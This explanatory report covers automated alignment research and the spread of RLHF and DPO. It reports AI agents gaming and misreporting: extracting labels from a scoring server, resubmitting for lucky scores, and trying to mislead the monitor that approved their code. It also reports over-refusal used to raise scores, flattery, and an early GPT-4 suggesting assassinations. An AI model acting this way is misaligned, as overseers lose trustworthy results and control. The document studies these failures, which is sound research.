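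OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. Its safety cases therefore rest partly on containment, and a convincing one would not necessarily mean the model is aligned.

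Outside assessors will examine some of the evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. One of the groups, Apollo Research, is putting a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
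- strong tests and adversarial probing do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. The claim about detectable reasoning is especially important because, if models can hide their reasoning, seeing no subversion in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

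## Using AI systems to develop alignment methods

Gathering this much evidence for every new model takes a lot of research, and few people do alignment research. AI agents might do much of this work. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes an experiment, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for building AI systems that do alignment research. Learning how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work, and people alone will be too slow to keep up if AI systems are by then doing most of the research that makes AI more capable. Like Leike, Carlsmith therefore wants developers to first build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which Leike has called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product). Building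 one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it might help people align a superintelligence if they can't do so alone.

AlphaEvolve's search for better probes automated one narrow design task. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies that gave agents much more freedom.

### Nine agents and one score

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The researchers chose this problem partly because it has a single measure of success, the PGR. This is the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised student that a method closes. Each agent had its own sandbox, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored its predictions. The correct labels stayed on the server.

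The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, a task on which Burns and colleagues had almost never got a PGR above 0.2. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion, small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and costing about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

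The comparison favours the agents because they started with the researchers' code for the published methods and could ask the server for a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this unlimited scoring made the test set more like a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods. With enough attempts, some methods will score well by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, though, because the best method also did well on maths problems that weren't used in the search.

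The agents needed only a little direction. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and finished with a PGR almost three times the researchers' 0.23. A fixed workflow also made the results worse, because it had agents run full experiments before quickly checking whether an idea could work.

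### How one of the methods works

Some of the agents' methods were very simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.78. It treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence about the right answer, which the student's own prediction can outweigh. Anthropic later tried this method on Claude.

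The method first asks the untrained student whether reply A or reply B is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Each time, it records log p(A) − log p(B), which measures how strongly the student prefers A. The average of these values is the student's overall preference. If the values change a lot with the wording, that preference is probably unreliable.

Next, the method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, depending on things like the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. It has no correct labels to check against, so it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most likely. It then combines the two sources with Bayes' rule:

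P(A is better, given the label) ∝ P(the label, if A is better) × P(A is better)

The last term comes from the student's estimate. Suppose the student gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. A's weight is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, and B's is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The corrected label therefore gives A a 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24), or 54%, chance of being better.

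Finally, the method trains the student on the corrected labels. The trained student is a better judge than the untrained one, so the method repeats the process twice, each time using the student's latest predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, correct the labels and retrain.

### From small Qwen models to Claude

The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, checking answers to maths problems and checking code. They could adjust the settings but not the method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, reports that the best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double the best result from the methods the researchers had tuned. The second idea reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student model's judgments before training, and the student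 was much weaker on code.

The harder test was on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The label-correcting method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify this method as the one that scored 0.78, which was not the top score, although Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes it as the winning one. The researchers tried no other method on Claude, so nobody knows whether the top-scoring one would have worked.

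Wen and colleagues explain that the model's untrained predictions about the production data were too weak to correct many labels. If the student in the example had given A a 50% chance instead of 70%, the formula would have produced a corrected label that gave A a 33% chance. The label would have stayed B, and the student would have learned the teacher's mistake.

They suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew because they asked it to answer with a single letter, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also conclude, more broadly, that agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with. Such a method works elsewhere only if those features are present there too.

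The agents also exploited the experiment. On the maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the coding problems, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. Others worked out correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found more. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

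Some of these shortcuts would have passed an ordinary generalisation check. The researchers had set aside harder maths and coding problems to catch methods that worked only on the training distribution, but methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on those problems. So they searched on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and kept maths and code for testing the finished ideas.

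### Ten failures and several benchmarks

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix problems that public benchmarks already measure. They chose ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, reward hacking and prompt injection (in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing). For each, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

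Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on the same failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator.

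For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has a closed fraction of 0.75. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product, so an agent can't do well by improving the model on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 give a score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.53. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give only 0.4.

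According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on this unseen benchmark and ran it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The improvements held for all ten failures. The chosen methods also outperformed the untrained models in nearly all of the behavioural audits with Petri, which are the cleanest of these tests because nobody used them to choose the methods.

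However, the audits suggest that much of the search was wasted. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The results for prompt injection were similar. Chen and colleagues looked at only four methods for each of two failures, so this may not be true in general, but the top benchmark score is a doubtful guide to which method is safest.

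The methods also made models less capable, and the study's checks were not sensitive enough to detect this. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it significantly reduced a model's score in general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. Because these tests were short, a score could fall by 11 to 13 points before the drop counted as significant. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the maths score fell by 10 points with the reward-hacking fix. Anthropic's announcement says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

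### Why several benchmarks mattered

To test whether the range of benchmarks helped, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others that the team had not seen. The negative figure means that the model got worse.

When the test was repeated on jailbreaks, three teams each had a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero. On two of the three benchmarks, agents could also score very well by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

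The fixes stopped generalising when the agents had only one benchmark to satisfy, even though the agents, the models and the search were much the same as in the main experiment. This is probably the most useful result in either study for anyone who wants a general method.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers implemented the 30 ideas they received, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

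But the human researchers couldn't run experiments. They had to submit one written idea, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, and some of that advantage is luck. A human idea scored zero if it failed the capability check, and its author couldn't fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison is not direct.

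On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. This headline comparison makes the difference look even larger because the human figure is the average for six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure is for the best method from each search. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both relied on the same core idea of training the model to give the answer it would give without pressure.

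A further experiment suggests that the agents' advantage came more from repeated trials than from better ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from the human proposals and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of searches did about equally well. The agents mostly refined techniques that were already popular, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This refinement is still valuable, since trying 150 versions of a known technique is tedious and an agent costs about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with the $150 an hour Anthropic paid its human researchers.

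### Aligning an early version of Claude

The August study also included an experiment on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

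This is impressive for so little data, but it doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. The 65% is the best of many attempts on the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on, and it covers only ten of the many failures that Anthropic's full training has to address. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks would undo the gains.

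A monitor also checked the agents' work for cheating and found it in 39 of the study's 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some methods involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods that the study reports.

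The true rate could be higher, since the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and might have missed the same things. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but it adds that future models may not.

### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

In April a method that worked on small models did nothing measurable for Claude, while in August the methods kept working on larger models. But the two studies differed in nearly every respect that might affect the result:

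| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weak teacher | Reducing known kinds of misbehaviour |
| Agents | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 per failure |
| What the agents had to improve | PGR on one chat task | Geometric mean of three to five benchmarks |
| Models used in the search | 0.5 and 4 billion parameters | 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Where the finished methods went | Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production system | Open models up to 4.7 times larger, in the same research set-up |
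| Result | No measurable gain | Gains on all ten failures |

One explanation is that the August agents had to satisfy several benchmarks. The single-benchmark experiments support this, and Wen and colleagues had recommended using more datasets after their own trial failed. But this can't be the full explanation, because the best method from April came from a search on one chat task and still scored 0.94 on maths.

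The methods may also have depended on the model in different ways. The label-correcting method needs a student model whose predictions are useful before training, and Sonnet 4's did not seem to be useful on the production data. Most of the August methods generate new training examples from whichever model they are fixing, so they adapt to a new model more easily.

Another possibility is that the August methods never faced such a hard test. Moving from a small open model to one a few times larger is much easier than moving to a commercial model with different data and training code. The experiment on Opus 4.8 doesn't test that harder move, because Sonnet 5 searched for a fix on that model directly. Neither study has shown that a method found on a small model improves Claude. Anthropic could test this fairly cheaply by running the August methods on the same early version of Opus 4.8, without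 letting an agent adjust them.

For now, the August results support running a new search on each important model more than reusing a finished method. Repeating the search could still be a general approach if it works reliably for other developers. But each developer would need suitable tests, and the search can only fix problems that those tests measure.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Both studies gave agents problems whose solutions could be scored, but much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automating this unscored research could lead developers to believe that a dangerous model is safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not scheming and focuses on honest mistakes that nobody notices.

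The argument depends on which tasks people can supervise. It's hard to write down rules for identifying a bus in a photo, but people recognise one easily, so they can supervise that task. On other tasks, people's judgement is systematically biased. For example, developers have to judge how much a test on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about a much more capable one, and they can't check that judgement by giving the capable model a chance to cause a catastrophe.

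Human researchers make mistakes on such questions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice but leaves the others.

Suppose a human researcher makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 82 errors and miss 18. Now suppose an agent trained to satisfy the same reviewers makes 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. At the same detection rates, the reviewers find only 11 errors and miss 19. The agent's work looks far better to them, even though they miss one more error. These numbers are invented. Training might also reduce subtle errors, but the reviewers would have no way to tell whether it had.

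Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, so the model under test can tell from the filename that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

Developers could combine studies badly even if each one were correct. For example, agents might write ten papers that each give some reason to think the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. Shared assumptions like this become harder to find as agents produce more research. A developer could ask an agent to choose the few most important papers, but would then have to trust its choice.

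Researchers in other sciences correct bad judgement by learning from mistakes, and Garriga-Alonso expects AI developers to do the same. Bowkis and colleagues reply that an overconfident safety assessment might lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone discovers the mistake, which could be catastrophic.

Chen and colleagues respond that their own kind of research avoids much of the problem, because people can test fixes on benchmarks instead of judging the agents' arguments. But people still have to choose the benchmarks. In another part of the August study, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring attempt got 48.0, more than twice the 21.6 of the best one that Chen and colleagues accepted. They rejected the 48.0 attempt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They had expected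 this problem and set up a check for it, but they would have had no check for a side effect they didn't expect.

Reviewers can also trust AI-generated research less. If they know that it contains errors but not where, they can give a hundred papers the weight of five. They would then lose much of the benefit of automation, but they wouldn't necessarily become overconfident. This works only if they discount the research by roughly the right amount, and a company eager to release a model has a reason to discount too little.

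Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas has so far taken them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are harder to verify, and they suggest training agents to explain their work clearly. The short papers in the August study are a step in this direction, since a monitor rejected any paper that did not match its code.

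### Which research people can check

Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is a serious obstacle, but thinks it affects some kinds of research much more than others. He distinguishes between three.

Work that raises a number, such as the PGR or a benchmark score, is the easiest to check. Both Anthropic studies are mostly of this kind. Ordinary empirical science is harder to check because researchers have to interpret experiments, though they can test their interpretations with further experiments. He thinks people have a good record of judging such work in fields like physics and biology, and that a lot of alignment research resembles it. Conceptual research, such as developing a theory of agency or deciding which threats matter, is the hardest to check. People can only think and argue about it, and their record is much weaker. Philosophers, for example, still disagree about centuries-old questions.

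Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical research first and using it to make conceptual research easier to check. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, interpretability and ways to detect scheming. If some of these methods proved reliable, people could use them to evaluate work they cannot judge unaided. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances.

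He also points out that alignment researchers won't be the only people working on this. Companies that want AI to design drugs or plan a business will also need to check work that is hard to judge, so they have a strong incentive to develop better methods. But those methods might arrive too late if AI systems learn to speed up their own development before they can do reliable work in other sciences.

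Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that empirical research is safe to hand over to AI systems. Even in an automated audit, which looks like a well-defined task, the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the scenario and how to describe what happened. They also doubt that existing forms of debate could check an overall safety assessment, because the assessment has to combine many uncertain judgements that depend on one another.

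Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree less on this last point than it might seem. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk, but he thinks people may be able to do that part without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of it as automation progresses.

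Some of this can be tested experimentally. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. They also suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Before relying on an agent's research to approve its successor, developers would then have some idea of which errors their reviewers miss.

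## How a method spreads beyond its developers

A method that passes review inside one company isn't general until other developers can run it and have a reason to. RLHF is the clearest example of an alignment technique that spread this way. Researchers used it to train simulated robots in 2017 and a commercial language model in 2022, but in 2024 people outside OpenAI were still working out details missing from the published papers.

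### From robots to paying customers

The 2017 experiments already involved two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, where Christiano and colleagues worked. One of the main aims was to reduce the need for human feedback enough to make it practical. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, at three to five seconds per comparison, so a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

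Parts of that first version were provisional. The researchers used one reinforcement learning algorithm for Atari games and another for robots. They trained several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but this made the results worse on some tasks. They also collected comparisons throughout training, because this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

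OpenAI then applied the method to text, including in a 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts. Much of the change with InstructGPT was in the data. Contractors had to write the first prompts because few customers sent instructions to a model that didn't follow them. Once OpenAI put an early version online, customers supplied real prompts by using it.

Those prompts were valuable. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks. They compared these models and InstructGPT with a baseline GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' demonstrations. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73% of the time, the FLAN model 30% and the T0 model 27%. The baseline, FLAN and T0 models were all trained without reinforcement learning, so most of the difference between them probably came from the data. A rival with the same algorithm but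 only public data would have had a worse product.

The project also gave companies a reason besides safety to want the method. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

### Details missing from the papers

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 summarisation results from scratch. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used. The researchers chose summarisation because summaries are short and fairly easy to judge. As base models, they used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which anyone can download.

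They list 25 details, some of which they worked out from OpenAI's old code and from how its released model behaved. One concerns the padding token, which fills out short texts so that a training program can process many texts at once. Programmers often use the end-of-text token as padding. Training ignores padding, so it then ignores the end marker too, and the model doesn't learn to stop writing.

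The end marker also matters for the reward model, which learns to give a meaningful score only there. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end marker therefore has no valid score. OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within the limit, and Huang and colleagues suspect it did so because OpenAI had given every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1.

Huang and colleagues also disabled dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO compares the probability the model now gives a token with the probability it gave when it generated the token. Before the first update these should be equal, but dropout makes them differ at random, which disrupts both the comparison and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

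They even found a mistake in the 2020 paper, whose formula for the reward model's starting weights leaves out a square root that the code includes.

Other details mattered much less. Padding on the left instead of the right changed the average reward by about 0.0005. Rescaling the rewards within each batch made summaries shorter and less popular, but the difference in popularity disappeared when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

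The reproduction worked, and larger models did better, as in OpenAI's study. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human ones nearly 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 may be biased toward longer summaries, but the models trained with PPO also beat the supervised ones at every summary length.

However, two of the runs with the smallest model failed. They achieved higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The researchers found whole sentences in the output with no spaces between the words. They had run each model size with four random seeds and otherwise identical settings, so the failures seem to have depended only on the seed. A team that trained one model and got a good result would not have known about this risk.

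### Training on preferences without a reward model

The reward model and the reinforcement learning loop make RLHF fiddly. PPO usually needs three or four models in memory, and the language model has to keep generating new replies during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop.

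They started from the usual RLHF objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for drift. For any reward r, mathematicians already knew which model does best on this objective. It takes the starting model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible reply, so the formula is of little practical use as it stands. But it can be rearranged to give the reward:

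r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In RLHF, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels out. That leaves a loss that depends only on the language model and its starting version. For a pair in which the person preferred A, it is

loss = −log sigmoid( β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)) )

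At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logs are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training then makes A 20 times as likely and B half as likely. The difference inside the sigmoid becomes 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37, and the loss falls to 0.53. With this loss, training is ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of pairs.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did as well as PPO or better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training simpler and more stable. Popular software libraries added it, and developers used it to train models such as Zephyr and Mixtral.

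*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much computing time these methods need. On the same prompts, DPO took about 4 hours on one server and PPO took about 28 hours on two, or 14 times as much machine time. PPO scored slightly lower on average across the benchmarks, but the researchers had not tuned it and think it could have done better.

DPO is still easy to get wrong. In an early comparison, the model scored 55.7 before any preference training and 55.2 after ordinary DPO. A version that adjusts for the length of the replies scored 57.3 with the best settings and 46.8 with the worst. DPO also isn't quite the same as learning a reward. When Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons, the reward implied by DPO was worse than the learned reward at predicting people's choices at all three model sizes.

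### A complete public recipe

Tülu 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and its release is about as complete as post-training recipes get. It includes:

- the model's weights after each stage of training, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters;
- the data, with about 940,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 354,000 preference pairs and 30,000 prompts whose answers a program can check;
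- the training code and settings, and the number of GPU hours;
- the tests, and a tool that removes test questions from the training data;
- the experiments that didn't help.

Papers rarely report failed experiments, but reporting them saves other people a lot of time. For example, Lambert and colleagues found that preference pairs aimed at maths and coding didn't improve either skill. They also made 383,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts, and these worked no better than one pair per prompt.

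The recipe covers only post-training. It starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the replies. It probably doesn't depend heavily on GPT-4o, because replacing it with an open Llama model lowered the average score only from 57.3 to 57.2.

For alignment, the weakest part of the release is the safety testing. The researchers set aside some tests that they didn't look at during development, but none of these measured safety. In the published results, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score also fell during training, from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after the final reinforcement learning, while its overall average rose from 60.6 to 65.1. Its final safety score was still much higher than the 75.2 of Meta's own post-trained version, but a developer who follows the same recipe should expect a similar decline in safety during training.

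### Why RLHF spread

The commercial motive was probably the most important reason RLHF spread. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work often makes a system more useful, and that companies already have strong reasons to pay for such work. Open base models, public preference data and shared code then allowed people without a large laboratory to try RLHF.

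The method also spread more easily because it kept working when people changed it. The original version used different algorithms for games and robots, InstructGPT used PPO, and DPO used no reinforcement learning. The judges changed too, from people to AI systems. When Lambert and colleagues tried five different AI judges, the resulting models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

These conditions mostly arrived together, and RLHF is a single case, so it is hard to say whether any one of them was essential.

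A method's faults spread with it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. Eight years earlier, OpenAI had itself reported that the simulated robot hand fooled its evaluator. Adoption is evidence that a method is practical and worth paying for, but developers will adopt a method with a serious flaw if the product still sells.

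RLHF also doesn't determine whose wishes a model serves. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible, but not yet to be harmless. A tester who posed as an anti-AI radical reported that the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. OpenAI had used the standard method to train that version, though it never meant to release it.

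### Where newer methods get stuck

Few newer safety methods have all the advantages that RLHF had:

| Condition | RLHF | Example of a difficulty with a newer method |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe that others can follow | Code and details public by 2024 | Google DeepMind tried the running average from Anthropic's probes and got worse results than with plain averaging |
| Data | Public preference pairs | Nobody has a large collection of real cases in which a model hid its goals |
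| Access to internals | Open base models | OpenAI keeps o3's weights private, so outsiders can't repeat the anti-scheming training on it |
| User traffic | Useful, with public substitutes | Predictions of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 2.4 with old public conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones |
| Computing power | Small next to pretraining | Each full run in the alignment pretraining study took about 20,000 GPU hours, for a fairly small model |
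| Safety tax | Low after OpenAI's fixes | Anthropic's first practical classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, which limited their use |
| A reason to adopt | Customers prefer the result | Scientist AI may be too expensive for competing companies |

Inoculation prompting comes closest to RLHF on these conditions, because any developer that can fine-tune a model can try it. Activation probes require access to a model's internals and realistic traffic, and debate slows training.

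Data is a problem even for methods that developers already use. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of 20 November 2024, no developer of a top 50 model on Chatbot Arena had released that model's post-training data. Outsiders could therefore use many of these models without being able to see what had shaped their behavior. Some public data also has legal problems. The Tülu team avoided ShareGPT, a well-known set of chatbot conversations, because the people who shared the conversations had never agreed to their use in training.

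The computing power needed depends heavily on model size. The final reinforcement learning for Tülu 3 took 8 GPUs 65 hours at 8 billion parameters, or 520 GPU hours. At 405 billion parameters, it took 256 GPUs 46 hours, or nearly 11,800 GPU hours. Most academic teams can afford the smaller experiment but not the larger one, so they can't check whether a method still works at that size.

The safety tax is easier to reduce than most of these barriers. At the rates Anthropic reports, a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would spend another $237 million a year to run Anthropic's first practical classifiers, or about $10 million to run the latest ones. A company might refuse the first cost but readily accept the second. Most of that reduction came from engineering, so a high tax isn't a good reason to give up on a prototype.

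A weak commercial motive is harder to fix. Customers notice when a chatbot gives better answers, but not when it has no hidden goals. Guest and colleagues therefore want governments and foundations to focus on work that reduces risk a lot relative to the usefulness it adds, since companies are likely to fund the rest anyway.

### Attempts to lower the barriers

Open tools have made testing much easier to share. Anyone with access to a model can run Petri's audits, and the Tülu evaluation suite lets others repeat the same benchmarks. These tools help less with training methods, which require permission to change the model.

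In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. It found some sycophancy in every model except o3, including its own. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

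Anthropic and OpenAI's evaluations of each other's models were useful because a company may have trained its models, deliberately or not, to pass its own tests. But the companies had only limited access to each other's systems, and they exchanged evaluations, not training methods. The results therefore show how the models behaved but not whether Anthropic's training would have worked on o3.

Public funding has also grown. The UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million along with computing power. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers, and its first round of grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. The money goes directly towards the problem that Guest and colleagues describe. However, to test their ideas properly, many of the researchers would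 also need permission to work on the inside of a leading commercial model, which the funding can't buy.

Plans in this area can quickly go out of date. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, another British programme, which at first aimed to build an AI system that would mathematically check the actions of other AI systems. AI advanced faster than expected, and in November 2025 the programme dropped the prototype and turned to verification tools that AI companies could use themselves.

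The most ambitious attempt to give outsiders access began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Those agreements have limits, but they give outsiders a new kind of access that covers training and internal use as well as the finished model. However, an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may still be unable to tell another developer how a method works.

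There seems to be no published multi-laboratory replication, in which several leading developers train their own models with the same alignment method and report the results in the same way. The closest cases, such as the separate studies of inoculation prompting and of debate training, are much less coordinated. Each team chose its own models and tests, so when their results differ, it is hard to say why.

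### The case for sharing, and for holding back

Huang and colleagues could reproduce OpenAI's RLHF work because OpenAI had released its code and a model. They needed the code to correct the paper's formula and the model to check their own results against OpenAI's. They also published their failed runs, so other people can study what went wrong. When a company keeps a method secret, everyone else has to trust its account of how well the method works.

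But publication can weaken a safeguard. Someone who wants to get past a classifier would benefit from knowing which attacks it misses. If a developer releases a model's weights, users can fine-tune away its safety training, and the developer can't take the model back. Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers consider sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes.

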